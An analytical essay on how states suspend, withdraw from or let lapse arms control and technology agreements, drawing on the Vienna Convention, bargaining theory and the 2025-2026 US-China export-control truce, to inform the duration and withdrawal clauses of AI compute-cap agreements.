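# Brinkmanship, suspension and re-entry in technology and arms control agreements, and how to design AI agreements that survive them

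## What suspension, withdrawal, lapse and re-entry are

Governments often pull back from an international agreement without leaving it. A state may stop performing some of its obligations but stay a member, announce that it will leave and then change its mind, or let a deadline approach in the hope of better terms. States have used all these tactics in arms control and technology disputes, and anyone drafting an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) should expect them.

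In July 2025, for example, Ukraine's parliament voted to suspend the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. Russia is not a party to the treaty, and after its full-scale invasion in 2022 its forces laid such mines wherever there was fighting. On 18 July the Ukrainian government notified the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's records. The notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), is one sentence long. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, withdrew instead. Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Ukraine could not easily have done the same. Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, lawyers at the Ukrainian defence ministry, explained in the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa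 Convention* (2025) that the treaty's exit clause rules out withdrawal during an armed conflict. The Ukrainian government told parliament that it shared the treaty's purposes and meant to comply again once the military threat had passed.

A state that suspends an agreement, as Ukraine did, stops performing some or all of its obligations while the agreement continues to exist. Withdrawal ends the state's membership, usually after a period of notice. Lawyers also call this denunciation, and *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) treats the two words as equivalent. When one member withdraws from a treaty with many members, the treaty normally stays in force among the rest, but withdrawal from a two-party treaty ends it for both. An agreement lapses when its term runs out and nobody renews it. This requires no decision, so a government can cause a lapse by stalling and then blame the other side.

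Re-entry means taking up the obligations again, and how hard that is depends on how they stopped applying. A state that has only suspended its obligations can in principle start performing them again. A state that has withdrawn must rejoin, often with a new vote in its legislature. After a lapse there may be nothing left to join, in which case the parties have to agree to revive the old text or negotiate a new one.

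These categories overlap. A suspension can be partial, as when Russia suspended New START, the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty, in 2023 but undertook to respect its central limits (the caps, not the inspections and data exchanges used to check them). A suspension without a legal basis is also a breach. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) distinguishes sharply between breach and exit. A state that uses an exit clause acts lawfully and in public, and it faces different sanctions and a different loss of reputation from a state that cheats. A suspension can share features of both, because it is public like an exit but may be unlawful like a breach.

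### The default rules of treaty law

Negotiators can write almost any rules they like for leaving or suspending a treaty. Where they write none, the default rules come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969 and in force since 1980. The Convention covers treaties between states, so it does not apply to political declarations or pacts among AI companies. Its rules on ending and suspending treaties are in Articles 54 to 72 (official English text published by Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO 1980).

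Under Article 54 a party may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, under Article 56 a party may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give twelve months' notice. Many treaties have no exit clause. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* reports a study by the political scientists Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau, which found exit clauses in 60% of a random sample of 142 treaties, but in fewer than half of the security agreements.

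Lawyers still dispute when the "nature" of a treaty implies a right to leave it. In 1963 Humphrey Waldock, reporting to the UN's International Law Commission, proposed one list of treaties that a party could leave, including those for technical co-operation in scientific matters, and another of treaties that ran indefinitely, including disarmament treaties. The commission could not agree on the lists and settled for the vague wording of Article 56. A government that wants to leave an agreement limiting AI training will see it as technical co-operation, while one that wants it to stay will see it as disarmament. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that no state could leave, partly because the drafters had put exit clauses into comparable treaties of the same period and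 so must have left this one out on purpose. Helfer points out that a state that stops performing after a failed exit of this kind remains a party and may be in breach.

Article 57 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits a state to suspend a treaty if the treaty provides for it or all the parties consent. Otherwise the state needs another legal ground, and in practice states usually argue about the other side's breach or changed circumstances.

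Article 60 covers only *material* breach, which means repudiating the treaty without legal basis or violating a provision essential to its purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured party may then terminate the treaty or suspend it, in whole or in part. In a larger treaty, the other parties may do so only by unanimous agreement, but a party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any innocent party may also suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes everyone else's position. Arms limits are the usual example, since each state holds back only because the others do, and a cap on AI training would work in the same way. A state that suspends without a good ground may itself commit a material breach, which would give the other side the right to terminate.

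Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances, and Ukraine's law cites it, as Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) records. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach brought about. A state that meets these conditions may leave the treaty or take the milder step of suspending it. Zavorotko and Plotnikov accept that an outbreak of war would hardly qualify by itself, because states wrote the mine ban with wars in mind. They list what Ukraine has put forward instead: the extensive use of mines by an aggressor, the failure of the security assurances in the Budapest Memorandum, and what Ukraine describes as an intention to exterminate its people.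 The other members rejected the suspension at their meeting in December 2025, according to *States Parties Affirm*, a statement by the campaign group Norwegian People's Aid, and Norway, Austria, Switzerland and several more lodged formal objections. In an AI agreement, it would be especially hard to show that nobody foresaw the change. Everyone who signs will expect fast progress, so a sudden jump in capability is a weak ground for suspension unless the text names it as one.

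Under Article 65, a state that relies on any of these grounds must notify the other parties, give its reasons, and wait at least three months except in cases of special urgency. If nobody objects, it may go ahead. If somebody objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. If they don't reach one within twelve months, Article 66 allows either side to start a conciliation procedure through the UN Secretary-General, whose outcome is not binding. Ukraine's notice gave no reasons and dated the suspension to the day before the notice. Ukraine could argue that special urgency justified skipping the three-month wait, but that exception would hardly excuse its failure to give reasons.

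Under Article 68, a state may revoke its notice at any time before the notice takes effect. This matters a good deal in bargaining, because a government that has given six months' notice has six months in which it can offer to revoke it in return for concessions. Once a suspension is in force, Article 72 releases the parties from performing the treaty towards each other but leaves the rest of their legal relationship intact. They must also refrain from acts that tend to obstruct the treaty's resumption. The Convention does not list such acts. Demolishing the inspectors' facilities would surely count, while stockpiling the restricted weapon is more arguable.

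The rules on suspending a treaty are stricter than the rules on leaving one. Under an ordinary exit clause, a state can leave on its own, and most clauses do not require it to explain why. To suspend, it needs everyone's consent, a clause that allows it, or a ground that the others can contest. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* classifies withdrawal as a tool that one state can use by itself and formal suspension as a collective one. Under Article 44, a right to suspend granted by the treaty covers the whole treaty by default, so a party that wants to be able to halt inspections but keep the caps needs wording that allows it.

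### Which states the Convention binds

The United Nations' official status list, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, showed 118 parties in April 2026, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties* adds Seychelles, which acceded in May. China, Russia, Ukraine, Britain, Germany and Japan are all parties. The United States signed in 1970 but has never ratified, and France and India have not signed. So the Convention does not apply, as a treaty, between the United States and China, the two states that would matter most to any limit on AI computing. They are bound only by customary law on treaties, which consists of rules that states follow out of a sense of legal duty, whether or not they have signed anything.

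Much of the Convention is customary law, though exactly how much is unsettled. In 1997 the International Court of Justice decided a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over a treaty to build dams on the Danube. Hungary had suspended work on the project and then, in May 1992, purported to terminate the treaty. The court held that Articles 60 to 62 reflect custom in many respects, and rejected Hungary's plea of changed circumstances. ASIL's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), a guide for American judges, quotes the State Department's position that "many of the provisions" are custom, which leaves the United States free to decide which ones. Helfer considers it an open question whether Articles 54 and 56 are custom, but notes that the commentator Mark Villiger thinks Article 56 has since become so.

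Even the parties are not all bound by the same rules. China and Russia have both made reservations to Article 66, so neither has accepted compulsory conciliation. Finland has declared that it will not apply the corresponding substantive rules in its relations with any state that has made such a reservation. Argentina and Chile reject Article 62. A drafter who wants any of these rules to hold between the United States and China would do better to copy them into the agreement than to rely on the background law.

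### Brinkmanship and the critical risk

The standard account of why stepping out of an agreement puts pressure on others comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that a threat to start a nuclear war that would ruin both sides is hard to believe, because the threatener would be better off not carrying it out. His solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance". Instead of promising to bring about the disaster, the threatener takes a step that makes it somewhat more likely, by a route that neither side fully controls, and keeps that risk in place until the other side gives way. Brinkmanship means applying pressure in this way, by deliberately raising the risk of an outcome that both sides would find very bad.

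In treaty disputes, governments lose control through more ordinary events than an accidental missile launch. A legislature refuses to renew the treaty, the other side retaliates harder than expected, or its analysts assume the worst about data they no longer receive.

Suppose a state would lose 2 by conceding a point and 20 if the agreement collapsed, in whatever units it uses to value outcomes. If it holds firm, the agreement collapses with probability *p*; otherwise the other side gives in and the state loses nothing. Its expected loss from holding firm is 20 × *p*, which is less than 2 when *p* is below 10%. The state should therefore hold firm at a 5% risk, where it expects to lose 1, and concede at a 15% risk, where it expects to lose 3. Game theorists call this threshold the critical risk, and in this simple case it equals the loss from conceding divided by the loss from collapse.

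If the other side would lose 5 by conceding and 20 in a collapse, its critical risk is 25%, so it can tolerate risks that would make the first state concede. Much of brinkmanship is persuading an opponent that one's own critical risk is higher. A state's critical risk falls if holding firm would win it only a compromise. If the first state would still lose 1 under that compromise, its expected loss from holding firm becomes 1 + 19*p*, and its critical risk drops from 10% to about 5%.

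Drafters should worry about two features of this arithmetic. First, the state acts on its estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. A government that puts the risk at 6% when it is really 30% will hold firm to save 2, although its true expected loss is 6. Second, small risks add up over repeated disputes. If a state runs an 8% risk in each of five disputes, it stays under its threshold every time, but the chance that the agreement collapses in one of them is 34%.

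### Why a state may step only halfway out

The same numbers show the appeal of suspension. Suppose that a notice of withdrawal would end in collapse half the time and a suspension one time in twenty. For the state above, withdrawal has an expected cost of 10 and suspension a cost of 1, against 2 for giving in. Only the suspension is worth trying, even though the demand behind it is the same. (The figures are invented, but the ordering is probably right in most cases.)

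A state that has suspended also keeps some bargaining power because, unlike a state that has withdrawn, it can still threaten to leave. It can stop sending data, then stop admitting inspectors, and offer to restore either one. The other side must then either keep complying alone or respond in kind, which might end the agreement. Schelling saw the value of leaving the opponent with the last clear chance to prevent disaster.

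Suspension also has legal advantages over withdrawal. The suspending state remains a party, with a seat at meetings and a say over amendments, and Zavorotko and Plotnikov emphasize that Ukraine is still a member of the mine ban. Returning is easier too. An American president who withdrew from a treaty might need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to rejoin it, whereas ending a suspension would ordinarily require no new ratification. But these advantages depend on the other parties tolerating the suspension, and the other members of the mine ban insist that Ukraine is still bound by every obligation it says it has suspended.

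The idea that leaving can be a way of being heard goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines what people do when a firm or an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can go elsewhere (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Complaints carry more weight when the complainer could credibly leave, but if leaving is very easy, people may never bother to complain, and the organisation loses the members most likely to have improved it. In Hirschman's account, loyalty keeps members in place long enough to use their voice.

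Helfer applied this to treaties in *Exiting Treaties*. States often leave an agreement, or threaten to, because they want to change it and still want something from it. The United States left the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific body, in 1984, and withdrew its funding. It rejoined both after pressing them to change. The Soviet Union and its allies had done much the same in the 1950s with those two bodies and the World Health Organization. When the Soviet bloc came back, the organisations treated the absence as a pause in participation and accepted part of the unpaid dues. The Uruguay Round of trade talks ended in the 1990s with a harsher version of this tactic. The United States and the European Communities withdrew from the old trade agreement, the GATT, and joined the new World Trade Organization, so developing countries had to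 accept the whole new package or lose the benefits of the old one.

These cases show that exit can work as a bargaining tool, but the organisations involved needed the leaver's money or market, and they could wait. UNESCO, a cultural body, survived nineteen years without the United States, but an agreement that restrains a fast-moving technology could not survive such a long absence.

Helfer also explains why negotiators cannot simply abolish the tactic. An exit clause works like insurance, making states more willing to join and to accept deeper commitments. If the clause is too easy to use, however, states will use it, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and partners who fear this will invest less in their own compliance. States that place enough value on future dealings are less likely to leave or threaten to. If the clause is too strict, states may refuse to sign,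 or may sign and then cheat when compliance becomes more burdensome.

### Compute, training runs and breakout time

For AI, such an agreement would most likely restrain computing. To train an AI model, developers run one enormous calculation, called a training run, on thousands of specialised chips. The run adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until the model performs well. Compute is the computing power used to train or run models, and engineers count training compute in arithmetic operations. Other things being equal, more compute gives a more capable model. Compute is also easier to count than capability, because it depends on physical chips that fill large buildings and draw a great deal of electricity. Many proposals for AI agreements therefore centre on a compute cap, an agreed upper limit on the operations used to train one model.

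In nuclear diplomacy, breakout time is the time a state would need to make enough material for one bomb. More generally, it is the time a party needs, after it stops complying, to reach the capability that the agreement was meant to prevent. If an agreement caps training runs at 10^26 operations, a state with 100,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, could reach the cap in about twelve days. A run ten times the size of the cap would take about 116 days, or 23 days with half a million chips. Real rates depend on the chip and on how well the chips work together. Better training methods also steadily reduce the operations that a given capability requires, so a fixed cap becomes looser each year.

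A state that leaves a missile treaty still has to build the missiles, but a state that suspends an AI agreement can begin breakout the same day, because it can use the chips it already has for permitted training. The forbidden run can also finish before conciliation starts, since the Vienna Convention requires twelve months to pass first, about three times the length of the 116-day run. Because the trained model is a file, a state could suspend, train the model, copy the weights, and then resume every obligation while keeping the forbidden model. There is a good argument that Article 72 forbids such a run during a suspension, because restoring the cap would no longer return the parties to their earlier positions, but no court has had to decide the question.

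## Choosing the duration and the renewal dates

If an agreement has an end date, a party can also get out of its obligations by waiting. New START, which allowed only one extension, lapsed this way in February 2026. Drafters have to decide how long an agreement will run and what happens if nobody acts by the end date. The agreement may lapse or continue, or a restriction that one side had suspended may return.

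The main options are a short term of a few months or years, a long term of a decade or more, and no end date. A short term lowers the stakes of the first negotiation, but the parties must negotiate again soon. A long term gives each side more reason to comply and also more reason to fight over the wording. Without an end date, the parties have no scheduled occasion to demand changes, so a dissatisfied party is more likely to seek them by threatening to suspend or withdraw.

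### Why states often choose short terms

Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that a short term can be a more believable promise than a long one when nobody can predict who will gain. Her evidence is a random sample of 234 agreements in the United Nations Treaty Series, dating from 1925 to 2004. More than half have an end date. Coders judged that 60% of them dealt with highly uncertain conditions, and separate coders recorded the terms so that one judgment would not influence the other. Fixed terms were more common where uncertainty was high.

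The 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which divided the export market into quotas to keep prices up, shows why. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African producers had fast-growing capacity and wanted room to expand. A limited term with a scheduled renegotiation settled the dispute, because every member could gain by complying until the end and then bargain over new shares. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% over that period. Koremenos thinks the United States would probably have refused an agreement of indefinite length, since it wanted to prop up Latin American economies during the Cold War and had no lasting interest in managing coffee prices. Similarly, a government that expects its own chip industry to grow will not accept a permanent quota based on this year's output.

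According to Koremenos's earlier article *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), states use fixed terms more as uncertainty and their aversion to risk increase, and less as the cost of doing so increases. In another earlier article, *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, she also considers noise, meaning changes in outcomes that the agreement did not cause. Renegotiation is useful because the parties have learned how the agreement works, and noise makes that harder to learn. Outcomes under an AI training agreement would be very noisy. If a rival's models improved sharply in the first year, the other side could not easily tell whether the rival had cheated, found better training methods, or had plenty of room under the cap. That is a reason to avoid very short terms, even in a fast-moving field.

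States appear to renegotiate investment treaties once they discover the legal and political consequences of what they signed, as Haftel and Thompson (2018) argue in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*

The duration each state should want also depends on how it expects its power to change. The law article *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* points out that a state that expects to grow stronger gives up the chance of a better deal later if it accepts terms that make exit difficult. A state that is behind in AI but expects to catch up should therefore ask for a short term, and a leader that expects its lead to shrink should ask for a long one. If each government expects to gain on the other, both will want a short term, although at least one must be wrong.

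### How a long future affects bargaining and enforcement

James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) explains why a long time horizon has two opposite effects on cooperation. Fearon agrees with earlier theorists that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because they have more to lose later by cheating now. Those theorists called this expectation the shadow of the future. But states must first agree on which deal to enforce, and a long future makes that harder.

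In the model's enforcement phase, two states share a gain of 1 a year, and each receives a share *z*. A state that cheats while the other complies gets *a* a year, where *a* is more than 1. Once the other side notices, co-operation ends for good and each state loses *c* a year. The detection lag, Δ, is the time between the start of the cheating and the response, and *r* is the rate at which states discount future gains. The agreement is enforceable if, for each state,

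*r*Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *z*)].

This condition is easier to meet when the states are patient (a small *r*) and monitoring is good (a small Δ). An even split also helps, because the state with the smaller share is more tempted to cheat.

Before that comes the bargaining phase. There are two possible deals, and the states disagree about which is better. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in, and each loses *c* a year while they have no agreement. If the better deal is worth *x* to the first state and the worse one *y*, and the dispute does not end at once, the average delay is

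(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]).

As *r* falls towards zero, the delay grows without limit, because patient states care more about getting the better deal for all the years to come and mind waiting less. Fearon gives an example in which *x* is 1, *y* is 0, each state's cost is 5 and the discount rate is 10%. Winning is then 20% better than giving in, the average delay is one year, and the states settle within a year 63% of the time. At a discount rate of 5%, the average delay would be two years. These figures describe the slowest outcome that the model allows.

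The same example suggests how much a short term could reduce the incentive to hold out. If the deal lasts forever, the better version is worth an extra 10 in present value, enough to offset about two years of holding out at a loss of 5 a year. If the deal lasts two years, the extra value is about 1.8, enough to offset about four months. This assumes that the next negotiation starts afresh. But Fearon observes that states that bargain repeatedly create precedents, so they may fight over a two-year quota as if it were permanent.

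Fearon's historical evidence is suggestive, though he presents it as preliminary. In the 1950s American officials knew the arms race was expensive, yet Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet economy could not keep up indefinitely and that the United States should not give up its advantage for little in return. This was the reasoning of a government that expected a long contest and was willing to wait. But Fearon concedes that researchers can't easily measure how much leaders discount the future, and other explanations for the stalemate, such as the difficulty of inspecting Soviet territory, are also credible.

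A fixed term weakens the incentive to comply as its end approaches. Suppose a state gains 0.5 a year from complying and 3 a year from undetected cheating, and loses 0.5 a year if the agreement breaks down. If detection takes two months, the state gains about 0.42 more by cheating than by complying over those months. Once the agreement breaks down, the state is worse off by 1 a year than if it had complied, for the rest of the term. It therefore gains by cheating whenever the agreement has less than seven months left, unless it expects a renewal that cheating would put at risk. A partner that foresees this may stop complying even earlier, and the whole agreement may unravel.

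Governments publish their export controls, so the other side can react to a change the same day. A secret training run is harder to detect. Two governments might therefore safely exchange two-month promises about published regulations, but under a two-month promise about training compute, either one could gain from cheating for the whole term.

### What happens just before a deadline

Laboratory experiments suggest that negotiators will use whatever time they have. *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), by Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker, describes four experiments in which pairs of volunteers negotiated anonymously over computers to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of a cash prize, and a pair that had not agreed by the deadline got nothing. Agreements bunched in the final seconds. Changes in the conditions, such as what the players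 knew about each other's prizes, affected how they split the tickets but had much less effect on when they settled. Lawsuits follow a similar pattern. In one sample that Gerald Williams studied in 1983, 70% of the cases settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day itself.

Emin Karagözoğlu and Martin Kocher's *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* (2019) compared bargaining under different amounts of time pressure. First proposals and concessions were much the same, but pairs under more pressure failed to agree more often, especially if their opening demands were far apart. They were also less likely to settle on an equal split. So a short negotiating window is most dangerous when the parties start with very different demands, as they probably would over an AI cap.

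The volunteers could not extend their deadline, but governments usually can, which can weaken the pressure to settle. Fearon found that the deadlines trade negotiators announced for themselves did little to extract final offers. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, the main concessions came in May 1967, just before the US president's authority to negotiate ran out, and the administration had not asked Congress to renew it. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass three times while each waited for the other to move on farm subsidies. The December 1990 deadline may have carried less weight because American law already provided for a two-year extension. An end date that the parties cannot move puts pressure on them to settle, but it leaves them no way out if they misjudge each other.

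### The US-China export-control truce

The truce the United States and China reached in late 2025 has a movable deadline of this kind. Both governments had been adding export controls all year. In April 2025 China began controlling exports of certain rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. The same month it barred exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 16 American entities.

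On 30 September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the Affiliates Rule. The bureau keeps lists of foreign companies that cannot receive certain American goods without a licence. The rule extended those restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed firms. China responded in October with much wider rare-earth controls, which would have covered foreign products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. It also added controls on lithium battery technology and some industrial diamonds. President Trump then threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods.

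Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, and each side suspended its newest measures for a year. The American suspension began on 10 November, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China paused its October controls and the ban on the 16 entities. Until 27 November 2026, it also suspended part of a 2024 order against exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The suspension did not cover China's April 2025 licensing of rare earths, which remained in force.

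Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but the two governments did not extend the truce. Asked about an extension, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said "We'll see about that" and added that both sides were willing. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, thought the summit's main purpose had been to reaffirm a promise made in Busan that neither side would take steps the other regarded as major escalations. He saw no sign that the leaders had done so, and inferred that each government was probably divided over the terms. He also argued that escalating to win a de-escalation had become a dead end, because it did wide damage without producing stable leverage.

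On 23 September, 48 days before the truce was due to expire, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng and then announced an extension to 10 January 2027. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), Bessent said the two sides were exploring "a bigger deal", but he did not promise to finish it by the new deadline. He also said that China was keeping its pledge to buy American soybeans but falling short on other farm goods. Talks on AI were under way at the same time. The Chinese government welcomed the two extra months as a stable setting for economic co-operation, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). Both governments thus presented the short extension as a step towards a larger agreement.

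The legal acts came long after the political decision. The Bureau of Industry and Security published its extension on 9 November, the day the old suspension was to end. China's commerce ministry announced a matching extension the same day, in a statement that gave no other details (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Trump and Xi expected to meet soon afterwards at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year (AsiaOne, *China extends US trade truce by 2 months*, 2026). On 24 November the ministry extended its separate suspension on gallium, germanium and antimony from 28 November to 27 January 2027.

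In each of these steps, the governments suspended their measures rather than repealing them, so the measures return by default at the deadline. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, described two of the suspensions in *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) and *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026).

| Measure | End of the suspension | What happens if it returns |
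|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | 10 January 2027 | Exporters need a licence to supply any company that listed firms own by 50% or more, so they must trace who owns their customers |
| China's October 2025 controls | 10 January 2027 | Exporters need Chinese licences for more rare-earth products, including some made abroad, and for certain industrial diamonds and battery technology |
| China's ban on 16 US entities | Two months from 10 November 2026 | China bars dual-use exports to them; during the suspension, exporters may apply for licences |
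| Second clause of China's 2024 order | 27 January 2027 | China refuses in principle to let dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials go to the United States, and checks graphite exports more strictly |

If the governments let the first date pass without an extension, the Affiliates Rule and China's October controls would both return. The gallium ban would return 17 days later, so in the meantime China would have one more measure it could keep suspended or restore. China probably didn't choose the gap for this purpose, since the original end dates were also 17 or 18 days apart and China extended each suspension by about two months.

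Even the wording of the dates can cause a dispute. The American notice extends the suspension "through" 10 January in its summary but "until" 10 January in the passage setting the effective dates, and the two could differ by a day. Beijing is also 13 hours ahead of Washington in winter. Both differences would matter to exporters with goods in transit. Drafters can avoid this problem by stating the hour and time zone at which a suspension ends.

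### What the truce did not prevent

The truce held back particular measures, but both governments kept adding others. In August 2026 China tightened export controls on drone components to the United States and put six American entities on a countermeasures list. China was responding to actions by two US agencies, and its commerce ministry called the response restrained, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026).

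A larger addition came a week after the November extension. Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips could still rent time on them in data centres abroad. On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security filed a rule to restrict this, which took effect on 19 November. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or in certain other countries. The rule applies worldwide.

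The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common model from 2022, would reach it. Centres that already provide such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned customers.

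*China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the rule came days before Trump and Xi were due to meet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the aim as stopping companies from using foreign data centres to get round existing limits, and does not mention the meeting. It also states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Morrison Foerster's lawyers mention worldwide concern about chips reaching China illegally and predictions of close scrutiny by Congress. Any of these concerns would also have been a reason to act in another month, so the date alone is weak evidence of a bargaining tactic.

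China's commerce ministry said the new rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders and promised countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Whether the rule broke the truce depends on what the truce covered. The American suspension applied to a different rule, which stayed suspended. If Triolo has described the Busan promise correctly, it was much broader, but it depended on what each side regarded as a major escalation. The United States could say the new rule closed a loophole, while China could call it a new restriction.

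An agreement with a fixed term should therefore also contain a standstill clause listing the kinds of measure that neither party may add during the term. The clause should specify whether closing a loophole in an existing measure counts as adding a new one. If an agreement without a standstill clause is extended by two months, companies know when the suspended measures might return but very little about what else could happen before then.

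### Choosing dates for an AI agreement

The case for short terms is strongest for the numbers in an AI agreement. Suppose the parties cap training runs at 10^26 operations, and better methods cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year. After two years, a developer could stay under the cap and train a model that would have needed nine times the cap at signing. After five years, the factor would be 243. At that rate, almost any figure would be out of date well before the end of a ten-year term.

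But every renewal date carries some risk of collapse. If that risk were 5% each time, an agreement with annual renewals would have about a 23% chance of failing within five years, and one with two-month renewals about 79%. The risk is surely lower for a two-month extension, since little is at stake and officials learn to process them routinely. But it would have to be about 0.9% or less per renewal for the agreement to be as safe as one renewed annually. Each date also gives somebody a chance to demand concessions, as single governments have done in the European Union's six-monthly votes on sanctions against Russia.

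The terms of an agreement don't all need the same duration. The duties to stay under a cap, report large training runs and admit inspectors could be permanent, while the level of the cap comes up for revision every year. Inspections would then continue whatever happened to the cap. This also reduces the end-of-term problem, because a state that cheated just before a revision would still face inspections and retaliation afterwards. But Fearon's model implies that states will bargain hard over permanent duties. Some governments would refuse to sign, much as the United States would probably have refused a permanent coffee agreement.

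*Automatic continuation* is a milder version. The agreement runs for, say, three years and then renews for three years at a time unless a party gives notice that it objects. A stalled legislature or a distracted minister therefore cannot end it by accident. Under the US-China truce, by contrast, the old controls return unless officials in both capitals act in time. Automatic continuation does little to stop a government that wants the agreement to end, but that government has to give notice openly and cannot blame the other side for a lapse.

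With *staggered dates*, different parts of the agreement come up for renewal at different times. If the parties failed to agree on a new cap in March, the rules on chip exports would stay in force until September, so both sides would still have something to lose. But if the part that one party values expires first, the other can keep the part it wants while demanding more to renew the expired one. Each date should therefore put at risk something that both parties want to keep, and there should be few enough dates that officials are not always negotiating.

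The third device is *review without expiry*, which sets a date for discussion but attaches no penalty to failure. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty moved to this arrangement in 1995. When it entered into force in 1970, it required a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Termination was not an option. The members chose indefinite extension and have continued to hold review conferences. The treaty carried on when the 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed document. But states without nuclear weapons gave up the leverage of a future vote, and many of them complain that the nuclear powers have since disarmed too slowly.

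An agreement to cap training compute would probably work best if the duties to report and admit inspectors were reviewed but did not expire, and the cap were revised every year. The parties would still have to choose what happens to the cap when they cannot agree on a new one, and this choice matters more than the revision date. If the old cap stays in force, it loosens in effect as training methods improve, so a state that dislikes the limit gains by stalling. If the cap falls by a set fraction each year unless the parties decide otherwise, stalling helps a state that wants tighter limits.

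The parties could set that fraction in advance from an agreed estimate of how fast training methods are improving, so that the permitted capability would stay roughly the same if they did nothing. They would have to argue about the estimate, and a state with secret methods would know more than its partners. Still, neither side would gain much from letting the date pass, and each would have a reason to negotiate before it.

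## Writing the withdrawal clause

A government that dislikes an agreed cap can wait for the next revision date or leave before then. The withdrawal clause determines which parties may leave, on what grounds, after how much notice, and whom they must tell.

### The clauses in four arms control treaties

Helfer describes the usual notice of withdrawal as a letter of two or three formulaic paragraphs that need only give the date of departure. Arms control treaties are the main exception. Since the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, most of them have used nearly the same formula, which lets a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject matter have jeopardized its "supreme interests". Later treaties also require the party to describe those events in the notice.

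Four treaties show how the other terms vary. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and New START capped their long-range nuclear forces.

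| Treaty | Length | Notice | Who must receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT (1968), Article X | 25 years, made indefinite in 1995 | Three months | All other parties and the UN Security Council |
| ABM (1972), Article XV | Unlimited | Six months | The other party |
| INF (1987), Article XV | Unlimited | Six months | The other party |
| New START (2010), Article XIV | Ten years, with an extension of up to five | Three months from receipt, unless the notice names a later date | The other party |

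Drafters should check notice periods against the treaty texts. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but it is three.

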